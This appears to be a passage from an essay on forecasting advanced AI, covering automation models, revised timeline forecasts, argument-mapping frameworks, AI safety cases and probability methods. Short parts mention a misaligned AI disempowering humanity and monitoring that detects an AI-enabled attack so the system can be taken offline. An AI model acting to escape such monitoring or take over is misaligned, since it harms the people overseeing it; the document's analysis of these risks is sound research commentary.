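- **Labour.** Humans do only the tasks that AI can't, so each remaining task gets more of their time. When AI has automated half of the tasks, the other half get twice as much human labour each, and at 99% automation the remaining tasks get 100 times as much. Kwa raises this quantity to a power well below 1, because adding researchers brings diminishing returns. If the power is 0.2, which is near the middle of Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up progress only 2.5 times.
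- **Computing power.** This also goes into the equation with diminishing returns. Its growth is an assumption: 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly.
- **The software's current efficiency.** Further improvements become harder to find as software gets better. In the middle of Kwa's range, software that is four times as efficient improves at about half the percentage rate for the same effort.

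The second equation calculates the share of AI research that AI can do from effective compute. This share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%. Raising the share from 50% to 73% takes a 4.5-fold to 67-fold increase in effective compute, depending on the settings. Raising it from 50% to 99% takes about a thousandfold increase with the fastest setting and a more than 200 million-fold increase with the slowest.

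The two equations form a loop, since more automation improves software faster, which increases effective compute and allows more automation. Kwa left out several things that could speed up progress, including superexponential growth and superhuman research taste, and AI in this model never automates all of the research. Even so, the median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

The settings that matter most are how quickly improvements become harder to find and how much extra effective compute each step in automation takes. Moving either one alone near the pessimistic end of its range still gives a date before 2036. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it down.

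The agreement between the two models indicates that the forecast of the early 2030s doesn't depend entirely on the disputed growth of time horizons. It is weaker evidence about AI itself, because Kwa built one of the models in about 15 hours from educated guesses, some taken from other timeline models. Its assumptions about computing power after 2030 also approximate those of the other model, the AI Futures Model, so both would be wrong if computing power grew much more slowly than they assume. Neither model can be tested properly on past data yet, because AI did little AI research before 2025.

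### From task length to speed-up and revenue

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. In the first quarter, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because METR had improved its measurements and new models had continued the fast recent trend.

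The AI Futures Project explains that Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the new pace. Nobody had measured the time horizon needed, so this part of the revision rested on his impression of that model.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published that summer, the group stopped relying on time horizon alone. It now prefers coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1. A simplified version of the calculation has three inputs, and Kokotajlo's median estimates for them were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Growing uplift minus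 1 from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028.

The forecast depends much less on how the goal is defined than it did before. If the Automated Coder needed an uplift of 32 instead of 20, it would arrive less than four months later. In 2025, Lifland and his co-author chose two time horizons for a superhuman coder, 10 years and 1.5 months, which are more than six doublings apart. At 4.5 months per doubling, that is a difference of more than two years.

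But the current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in April 2026. If the other inputs stay the same, raising the starting value from 1.04 to 4 shortens the wait from 44 months to 13.

The group's third method extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Each forecaster weighted the three methods, giving uplift the most weight, and the program combined them. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident.

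That inference deserves some caution because the methods differ only in how they set the requirement for an Automated Coder. They share the rest of the model, including its assumptions about computing power. The AI Futures Project also admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose inputs without looking at the results, but Lifland saw the simplified model's output before setting the inputs for uplift.

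### The November 2026 update

On 5 November, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their forecasts were less than three months old, and even the most aggressive had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%.

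After comparing several methods, all the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. This is the later milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
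|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

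The last method does roughly what Stan does and Squiggle can't. It takes the model's existing simulations and discards those that don't match the new observation. The remaining simulations have a median of February 2027. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median moved later, because the simulations that met both conditions had slower growth.

This is a sound way to update if the model's structure is right and only its settings are uncertain. But if fewer than 4% of simulations match what happened, an error in the structure could well explain the mismatch. If the structure is wrong, the simulations that matched may have done so for the wrong reasons, and their dates for later milestones are of little use. Lifland and colleagues checked both the settings and the structure for the cause of the miss but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations,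 which don't depend on the full model, still give 2027 or 2028.

The observation is also uncertain. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version of METR's report, saying it could help competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

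Kwa's first equation provides a rough check on METR's estimate. Labour has diminishing returns, so to make progress 1.7 times as fast, AI has to multiply the effective labour on each remaining task by much more than 1.7. Even at the end of Kwa's range where labour matters most, the multiplier would have to be about 4.5, which means automating 78% of research tasks. With the middle value used earlier, the share would be 93%. Kwa had assumed a share between 25% and 50% in January. If 78% is implausible, there is reason to doubt either METR's estimate or Kwa's equation.

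Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives some grounds for doubt, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Real research is messier than benchmark tasks, and the pieces of it that AI completes are much shorter. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than either AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. This is a strong objection to extrapolating time horizons from benchmarks, but it applies less directly to METR's new estimate, which concerns the overall pace of progress at a different company.

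Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also suspects that many people now changing their minds are catching up with evidence they should have considered months ago.

### Adjusting the output by hand

The forecasters have always adjusted their programs' results, sometimes to account for things they know the model leaves out. In December 2025, Lifland's simulations gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, mainly because the model left out the possibility that AI would also automate chip design and production.

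Other adjustments allow for unknown errors. The AI 2027 model gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland used 2030 instead. That caution looked justified when the group found errors that had made the model too fast, so Lifland again added time to the new model's output. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in summer 2026, thought the new model was too confident and lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. The November evidence then suggested that the new model had been too slow. Unknown errors can make a model either too fast or too slow, and one earlier case is weak evidence of which to expect.

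Kokotajlo did the reverse in December, trusting the model over his strong intuition that the Automated Coder was less than five years away. He expected the next few years to resemble AI 2027, perhaps delayed by a year or two, but concluded that his intuition was probably wrong and kept the model's later median. By November 2026 he again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. It is too early to tell whether his original intuition was right, but in this case the model moved him away from the view he now holds.

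titotal had argued that such models do more harm than good. In physics, titotal wrote, people expect a model to have a strong theoretical justification or to match existing data before they act on it, and this one did neither. Precise forecasts would make readers overconfident, so people should instead choose plans that work under many possible futures.

The AI Futures Project replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Law school, for example, requires a large investment now for benefits spread over a career. Someone who enrolls without considering AI is in effect assuming that it won't disrupt that career soon. Claiming "extreme uncertainty" doesn't specify a forecast, because it could mean spreading the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the next thousand years or taking seriously the short timelines of people at AI companies. Forecasters can use intuition alone or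 combine it with a model, and the group thinks combining them is better.

It also argues that a program produces predictions that people can check before AGI arrives. The November update supports this. The model had given a probability for the speed-up of AI research, so the group could tell within days how wrong the forecast was. The forecasters could also say how much of the five-year shift came from a bug, a new assumption or new data, which would be very hard if they had changed their minds through holistic judgement.

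A good record on these intermediate predictions would be a better reason to trust the dates, but so far the record is poor. An error in the AI 2027 model made it predict progress that was too fast. Even after the summer 2026 revisions, its replacement gave less than a 4% chance to the result METR reported less than three months later. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in a single update.

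The programs also leave out most of the reasoning behind their inputs. In the AI 2027 code, the most disputed assumption appears only as an instruction to make each doubling 10% shorter than the last. The arguments for and against it are in blog posts and comments, and changing the number doesn't show which of them a person has accepted.

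## How can the reasons for and against a forecast be written down?

Bayesian networks leave out reasons too. The small network gives claim A (a leading AI company's coding is fully automated by the end of 2030) a probability of 0.7 if computing power keeps growing. It doesn't record why the probability is 0.7, so a reader can't tell which objections should change it.

Reasons can also help to correct a forecast's probabilities. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a small language model to revise the forecasts of a larger one. The larger model answered each question along with several related ones, such as its opposite, and the small model received all the answers together. Its revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3% when it also received the larger model's reasoning, and by 2.7% when it received only the questions and probabilities. Some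 of the difference probably came from facts that the larger model had found online and included in its reasoning.

### Argument maps

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided everyday arguments into six parts. An argument for A might look like this:

| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the speaker wants others to accept | A leading AI company's coding is fully automated by the end of 2030 |
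| Grounds | Facts offered in support | The length of software task that AI can complete has been doubling every few months |
| Warrant | Why those facts support the claim | If this continues, AI will manage even the longest coding projects before 2031 |
| Backing | Why anyone should trust the warrant | The trend has held for several years and many models |
| Qualifier | How strongly the speaker makes the claim | Probably |
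| Rebuttal | When the claim would fail | Unless computing power stops growing |

A probability model keeps the claim, expresses the qualifier as a number and may include the rebuttal as a variable. It usually leaves out the warrant and the backing, which people often dispute. In the dispute over AI 2027, for example, titotal accepted METR's measurements but not the rule for extending them.

An argument map joins many such arguments with links that mark support or attack. Argdown, a notation developed at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lets people type a map as plain text, which a program then draws as a diagram. Here is a short map for A:

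```
[A]: A leading AI company's coding is fully automated by the end of 2030.
  + <Trend>: AI can complete ever longer tasks, and will soon manage whole projects.
    _ <Tidy tasks>: Benchmark tasks are much tidier than real engineering.
      - <Staff reports>: Engineers say that AI speeds up their real work too.
  - <Chips>: Computing power will soon stop growing at its recent rate.
    + <Energy>: New data centres can't get enough electricity.
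```

Square brackets mark a statement and angle brackets mark an argument. A plus sign means support, a minus sign means attack, and indentation shows which line is being supported or attacked. An underscore marks an undercut, an attack on the step from evidence to conclusion. For example, "Tidy tasks" is the argument that AI can complete longer benchmark tasks, but that we can infer little from this about real projects.

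The plus sign can mark either a cause or a reason to believe something. The sample in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, from the thesis on automating MTAIR's work, uses it to list rain and a sprinkler under wet grass as causes. In an ordinary argument map, wet grass could instead be listed under rain, as a reason to believe that it rained. Anyone who turns a map into a Bayesian network has to decide which kind of link each plus sign represents.

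In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published the best-known map of the debate about AI risk, and it became the starting point for MTAIR. The map connects disputed hypotheses, such as whether advanced AI will act as an agent, with the disaster scenarios and research programmes that depend on them. Researchers can use it to find where their disagreements begin, but it is an informal diagram without probabilities.

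MTAIR's team wanted to add the reasons for and against a forecast, but found no program that did everything they needed. In one dispute they considered, the first claim is that computers are already powerful enough for advanced AI because they can match the brain. A critic replies that training an AI is more like evolving a brain than running one, which would put the necessary computing power 30 years away. Someone else answers that developers can aim directly at their goal, which evolution couldn't do, and the critic objects that nobody knows exactly what the goal is. Each reply attacks an earlier argument and also changes the expected date.

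Semantica Pro, a program for mapping ideas, can record who is answering whom, but it can't represent the claim that an argument implies 50% faster progress. Analytica, which MTAIR used, can calculate with such numbers but is poor at representing models that conflict. A researcher who had used Semantica Pro wanted it to flag every claim that relied on a discredited study. He had found an experiment whose design seemed flawed, but 50 to 100 later studies cited it, and some based their own experiments on it.

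### Which arguments can stand together?

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed ignoring the content of arguments and looking only at which ones attack which. His abstract argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of attacks. A group of arguments can stand together if it meets two conditions:

- No argument in the group attacks another member.
- Whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member of the group attacks that outside argument.

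On the map, "Trend" can't stand alone because it doesn't answer "Tidy tasks". It can stand together with "Staff reports", which does. "Tidy tasks" fails because nothing answers "Staff reports". Someone who accepts that these three are the only relevant arguments should therefore accept "Trend".

Now suppose the critic produces measurements that contradict the engineers' reports, so that "Tidy tasks" and "Staff reports" attack each other. A person can then accept "Tidy tasks" alone, or still accept "Trend" and "Staff reports" together. Dung defined several rules for choosing between such positions. The most cautious rule accepts only arguments that a person can defend without first taking a side, so here it accepts none of the three. A more permissive rule allows either position.

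This is a useful check on whether a forecaster's position is consistent, and it can show that two people who disagree are both consistent. It doesn't indicate which of them is more likely to be right. It also treats all attacks as equally strong, so a weak objection that nobody has answered can defeat a good argument.

### Adding strengths

Quantitative bipolar frameworks add support links to Dung's attacks and give every argument a base score between 0 and 1. The base score is the argument's strength before anyone considers what supports or attacks it. A rule then works up from the bottom of the map to a final strength for the main claim. A common choice is DF-QuAD (Discontinuity-Free Quantitative Argumentation Debate), which has three steps:

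1. Combine the strengths of all the supporters with the formula 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × ..., and do the same for the attackers. A single argument keeps its own strength, and having none counts as 0.
2. Take the difference between the two totals.
3. Move the base score that fraction of the way towards 1 if the supporters are stronger, or towards 0 if the attackers are.

Suppose A has a base score of 0.5, "Trend" has a final strength of 0.6 and "Chips" has 0.4. The difference is 0.2, so A moves a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1:

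0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6.

If someone then attacks "Chips" with an argument of strength 0.5, "Chips" drops from 0.4 to 0.2, and A rises to 0.7.

The rule can produce strengths that could not all be probabilities, so this 0.6 does not necessarily mean a 60% chance that A will come true, even though the opposite of A, with the same arguments in reversed roles, gets 0.4. For example, a forecaster might divide the future into three periods in which full automation could first happen, and give each a base score of one third, a supporter of 0.6 and an attacker of 0.4. Each period then gets a strength of 0.47. The three strengths add up to 1.4, but probabilities could add up to at most 1, because automation can first happen in only one period.

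Repeating an argument also raises a claim's strength. If someone adds "Trend" to the map again in different words, the two supporters combine to 0.84 and A rises from 0.6 to 0.72 without any new evidence.

The rule also has no separate input for relevance. "Computing power has grown quickly so far" is certainly true, so people who score arguments by how likely they are to be true would give it a strength of 1. If it were the only argument on the map, A would also get 1. In a Bayesian network, the forecaster has to say how likely A is if the supporting claim is true, which might be only 0.7.

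Researchers who use these frameworks generally don't present an argument's strength as a probability. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) treats it as a measure of how acceptable the argument is. *MArgE* (2025), a method for checking claims with several language models, judges a claim true if its strength is at least 0.5 and false otherwise. Before using strengths as probabilities, someone would have to show, for example, that claims with a strength of 0.6 come true about 60% of the time. The base scores also need better justification. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026), which applies the method to opinions about peace agreements, leaves the task of finding a principled way to obtain them to future work.

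### Do forecasts match their reasons?

Irwin, Rago and Toni (2022), in *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*, use strengths more modestly, to check whether a person's forecast fits the arguments that person accepts. In their main example, a group forecasts the probability that the 2020 Tokyo Olympics will be cancelled or postponed, starting at 15%. Someone then proposes 75%, citing a poll in which 80% of the Japanese public want the games cancelled.

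Other members add reasons to raise or lower the proposed figure, along with points for and against each reason. Every forecaster votes on these points and gives a forecast. DF-QuAD converts the votes into a strength for each reason, and the forecaster's confidence score is the average strength of the reasons to raise the figure minus the average strength of the reasons to lower it. The forecast then has to pass two checks:

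- It must be above the proposed figure if the score is positive, and below it if the score is negative.
- The percentage change from the proposed figure can't be larger than the score. Someone with a score of −0.5 can lower 75% by at most half, to 37.5%.

If a forecast fails, the system blocks it until the forecaster changes the forecast, changes some votes or adds an argument.

The limit on how far a forecast can move is a serious drawback for forecasts about AI. The highest possible score is 1, so nobody can more than double the proposed figure in one debate. If the proposal gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, a forecaster could go no higher than 10%, however good the arguments were, but could go down almost to zero. The group could double the new figure in another debate, but careful forecasters have often started far too low on AI.

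Irwin and colleagues tested the method on records of four debates from a public forecasting site, with 242 users and 698 forecasts. These users had never voted on arguments, so software inferred their votes from their comments. It entered a neutral 0.5 if a user hadn't mentioned an argument, which was the most common case. The checks rejected 82% of the forecasts, and the researchers replaced each one with the nearest number that would pass.

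Accuracy improved in three of the four debates. The paper reports an average reduction in Brier score of 33%, but its figures for the four debates together show a fall from 0.217 to 0.204, or only 6%. The arguments may have contributed little even to that improvement. The researchers had set each proposal at the average of the forecasts from the same period, so the replacements moved people towards the crowd's view, which often improves accuracy by itself.

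*Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) drops the limit on size and keeps the check on direction. In one example, a small language model produced a supporting argument with a score of 0.6 and an attacking one with 0.4. With a base score of 0.5, the strength of the claim was 0.6, as in the calculation for A. But when the researchers asked the model directly for a forecast, it gave 40%, so they counted the forecast as incoherent.

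They ran the check on 2,923 forecasts from each of four language models. GPT-4o mini was right 69% of the time overall and 80% of the time on the 1,716 forecasts that passed. This implies that it was right on only about 53% of the forecasts that failed, little better than a coin toss. The check was therefore good at finding unreliable forecasts, but it didn't correct them, and a forecaster who has to answer every question can't discard the two fifths that failed.

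The evidence from people is weaker. At a London science festival, removing incoherent forecasts brought the averages on three questions closer to the prediction market and Metaculus figures, but on two of the questions only six people's forecasts remained. The researchers had also used those figures to decide which forecasts were coherent, so the result is partly circular. In an online experiment, 46 participants judged whether a fictional forecaster's prediction fitted his votes. They agreed with the formal check in 96 of 184 cases. In most of the other cases, they accepted a forecast that failed the check.

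The later paper *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) combines arguments from several language models and merges those that make nearly the same point, so that repetition doesn't add strength. If two models raise the same objection with base scores of 0.2 and 0.7, the merged objection gets their average, 0.45. Counted separately, they would have had a combined strength of 0.76. The gains in accuracy were mixed and came mainly when the models contributed different arguments. Adding a second layer of arguments that supported or attacked the first often made the forecasts worse.

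The best framework may also depend on the task. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) reports tests in which quantitative frameworks did best when language models reached decisions through debate, while frameworks without scores improved fact-checking against retrieved documents.

### Safety cases as predictions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is also a forecast, because a company that claims its AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyber attacks is predicting what will happen after it releases the system.

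Engineers have two common notations for safety cases. In claims-arguments-evidence notation, a main claim rests on smaller claims and the smallest claims rest on evidence, with an argument for each step. Goal-structuring notation has much the same parts but calls a claim a goal, an argument a strategy and an item of evidence a solution. It also has separate symbols for assumptions and for the context in which a claim applies.

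Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through a hypothetical case about cyber attacks. One of its claims is that the company would detect a new kind of attack and take its AI offline within seven days. This rests on three smaller claims:

- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- Staff revise the safety case within five days of that.
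- The company takes the AI offline within one day of finding that the system is no longer safe.

The three periods add up to seven days only if there is no delay between them. Barrett and colleagues state this assumption as a separate claim, which serves the same purpose as Toulmin's warrant. Critics can then dispute that claim directly, since delays between teams are common.

A reason to doubt part of a safety case is called a defeater. Suppose the evidence for the last step is a successful test of the company's emergency procedure. A critic could raise three kinds of defeater:

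- **Rebutting:** evidence against the claim itself, such as a past incident in which the company took three days to switch off a system.
- **Undermining:** doubt about the evidence, such as incomplete records of the test.
- **Undercutting:** doubt about the step from the evidence to the claim. Staff who follow the procedure in a test may not follow it under real pressure.

Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. If a defeater (an objection to a claim) is unresolved, that claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. This is as strict as Dung's framework, in which an argument falls if nothing answers an attack on it. But a safety case can only fail this way if someone thinks of the defeater, and the developers have an incentive to believe their system is safe. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend asking outsiders to look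 for flaws. They cite the case of a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

A safety case can depend heavily on ordinary forecasting. Another step in the hypothetical case, for example, is the claim that an AI-enabled attack won't cause more than $1 billion of damage within seven days of detection, because no new kind of attack ever has. The reference class for this forecast is mostly human attackers, who may be a poor guide to what AI could do.

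### Calculating confidence

Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate how confident to be in the seven-day claim. For illustration, they gave the three smaller claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, based on the evidence for each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 43%. A more cautious method is to add up the doubts (40%, 10% and 20%) and subtract the total from 100%. This gives 30%, the lowest possible figure however the claims are related. If the doubts overlap completely, so that the two stronger claims fail only when the weakest one does, the figure is 60%. Some overlap is likely, because the same team and budget might support all three steps.

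The full calculation also includes four supporting assumptions, such as the absence of delays. With these included, multiplying the probabilities gives about 20%, and subtracting the summed doubts from 100% gives zero. For either method to reach 95%, each of the seven components would need a probability of about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, and the seven components are only a small part of a full safety case.

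These methods can also give more careful work a lower result. If an engineer splits a vague step into two clear ones, the argument becomes easier to check, but there is another number below 100% to multiply. Bloomfield and Rushby let users raise the result by hand to compensate, which makes it more subjective. They advise against taking the final figure literally and recommend using it to compare versions of an argument or to decide which doubts to investigate next.

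In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed the methods proposed for calculating confidence in such arguments. The inventors had usually supported a method with an example where it gave a plausible answer, rather than testing it in experiments or on past cases. Graydon and Holloway looked for counterexamples and found that the methods could also give implausible answers. For example, a method might average confidence over ten hazards. If a safety case deals with nine of them at 99% confidence and ignores the tenth, the average is still 89%, even though the tenth could cause a disaster.

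Bloomfield and Rushby don't think this criticism applies to Assurance 2.0, because users calculate confidence only after checking the logic of the argument, and the calculations are deliberately cautious. Checking the logic should reveal an ignored hazard, but this defence doesn't show that arguments with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of calculating confidence and only one, who used Bayesian networks, had a positive view. Another alternative is Dempster–Shafer theory, which distinguishes a lack of evidence for a claim from evidence against it.

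### When the argument itself is wrong

Being 95% confident in a safety case doesn't mean there is a 5% chance of harm. A system can turn out to be harmless even if the argument for its safety was bad, and a sound argument may still allow for a small risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a rule that keeps these possibilities apart. If X is the harmful event, then

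P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a safety case has a 95% chance of being sound. The risk of harm is 0.1% if the case is sound and 10% if it is flawed. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the case is flawed, which the safety case itself doesn't cover.

The rule matters most when an argument gives a tiny probability. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report contains an estimate that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Lowering the reported figure would hardly change the overall risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes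 a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. With the same assumptions about flaws, the overall risk would still be one in a million.

These are the same two numbers as in the collider argument that Yudkowsky criticised. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to have accurate values for them, but argue that even rough values show that the report's figure can't be the whole risk. This conclusion is more limited, and it is convincing. As some evidence of how often experts make mistakes, they cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that leading journals attract, and many errors never lead to a retraction. They also report that hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

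An argument can fail because of its background theory, the model built on that theory, or the calculations. In the AI 2027 forecast, the mistake in the code was a calculation error, and ignoring diminishing returns to research was a fault in the model. Critics of time horizons question the background theory that task length is a good guide to automation. If a forecast has a 90% chance of being adequate in each of the three respects, given that it is adequate in the others, it has a 27% chance of containing at least one serious flaw.

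Doubt about an argument pulls an extreme estimate back towards whatever the forecaster would believe without the argument, so it raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. It usually has little effect on moderate estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but some of the estimates in the debate about Carlsmith's report are extreme. The table below applies the rule to three estimates of AI risk, with invented figures for the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one.

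| Estimate | If the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Carlsmith | 5% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Soares | 90% | 20% | 30% | 78% |

Thorstad's figure rises about 2,500-fold, even though his argument has the smallest chance of a flaw. Carlsmith's barely changes.

A second, independent argument can reduce the problem. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Arguments about AI are rarely that independent. For example, the AI Futures Project's three methods of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive overlap.

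The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. Carlsmith's premises don't indicate how dangerous AI would be if his reasoning about them were wrong. A forecaster could use another argument to estimate that risk, but that argument might also be flawed. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that no argument can fully allow for its own failure, so the forecaster eventually has to rely on holistic judgement.

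## Is a single probability the right way to state the uncertainty?

A forecaster who gives an AI catastrophe a 50% chance could have plenty of evidence or almost none. Similarly, heads has a 50% probability for both of Alexander's coins, the fair one and the one biased in an unknown direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls this the difference between the balance of the evidence (which way it points) and its weight (how much there is).

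One reply is that the difference shows up in how far new evidence moves the probability. Suppose someone thinks every possible bias of an unfamiliar coin is equally likely. If the first toss lands heads, their probability of heads on the next toss rises from 50% to 67%. After 50 heads and 50 tails, one more head raises it from 50% to only 50.5%. A forecaster could therefore give a single probability and add how easily new evidence would change it.

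A single probability for each outcome doesn't account for how people bet. Daniel Ellsberg devised a problem in which an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet that a marble will be red than that it will be blue, as if blue were less likely than red. They would also rather bet that it won't be red than that it won't be blue, as if blue were more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. These people may prefer known odds, or they may suspect that whoever offers the bet knows what is in the urn.

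### Probabilities of probabilities

A forecaster can show the weight of the evidence by spreading belief over several possible values of a probability. Bates, a health economist who also writes as Froolow, did this for Carlsmith's premises in *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022). Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, who gave probabilities for six steps adapted from the premises, assuming that somebody invents AGI. The six averages multiply to 18.7%.

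A program then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%. The reasoning is that a high answer can't make up for a low one. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and a sixth answer of 100% doesn't change the product. Open Philanthropy gave the essay a $25,000 prize in a contest, although its judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

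To see what the method does in a smaller case, suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is independently equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The probability of catastrophe is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, all equally likely. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same result as multiplying the two steps' average probabilities of 50%. About 250 out of 1,000 such cases would end in catastrophe, so an insurer who set prices by the median would charge too little to cover its claims.

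Uncertainty about independent steps therefore lowers the median but does not change the mean. Critics of the essay argued that decisions should be based on the mean, and the survey's figures support them. The mean of the 5,000 results was about 9.65%, six times the headline figure. Bates had reported the geometric mean of the odds, which very low values reduce sharply. The 18.7% also came from averaged odds. With arithmetic means for the six steps, the product is 9.74%, almost the same as the mean of the simulations.

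Even 9.65% probably understates what the respondents believed, because the program treated their answers to the six steps as independent. Multiplying each person's six answers together and then averaging the results gives 17.3%. In one critic's example, an optimist gives every step 10% and a pessimist gives every step 99%. The average of their overall estimates is 47%. Drawing each step's estimate at random from either person gives an average of only 2.6%, because most draws combine pessimism about some steps with optimism about others.

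The spread of probabilities is still useful when someone can investigate further. If the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the right figure for a bet today is 25%. But research that showed which figure was correct could change a government's whole policy. If the risk were 25% either way, that research would find nothing. Bates recommended studying whether people could contain a misaligned AI once it had gained some power. Self-described experts gave such an AI a 76% chance of disempowering humanity, while respondents as a whole gave it 57%, the widest gap on any step.

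Murray and colleagues also run ranges through a simulation to estimate the probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum. A regulator worried about rare disasters needs that figure more than the average. For a single bet, though, only the mean of a distribution over probabilities matters, so the distribution gives no reason to prefer the well-tested coin to the unfamiliar one.

### Ranges

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. There is no reference class for judging how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and any exact probability seems arbitrary. John Maynard Keynes made a similar complaint about predicting when a new invention would become obsolete. Many philosophers conclude that a reasonable person would have a range of probabilities for the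 toothpaste, such as 10% to 80%.

A credal set formally represents one person's belief as a set of probability distributions. It works like a committee whose members each have exact probabilities but disagree. The lowest probability that any member gives a claim is its lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability.

Suppose claim A is that a leading AI company's coding is fully automated by the end of 2030, and claim B is that AI sets the company's research directions within two years of that. If a forecaster puts P(A) between 0.4 and 0.8 and P(B | A) between 0.3 and 0.7, the probability of both lies between 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The ranges for longer chains quickly become uninformative. If each of ten steps has a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, given the steps before it, the probability of all ten lies between about 0.001 and 0.35.

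Exact probabilities can also produce a range. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) explains that the probabilities of two events determine only the limits of the probability that both happen. The seven-day claim in the hypothetical safety case could therefore have any probability from 30% to 60%.

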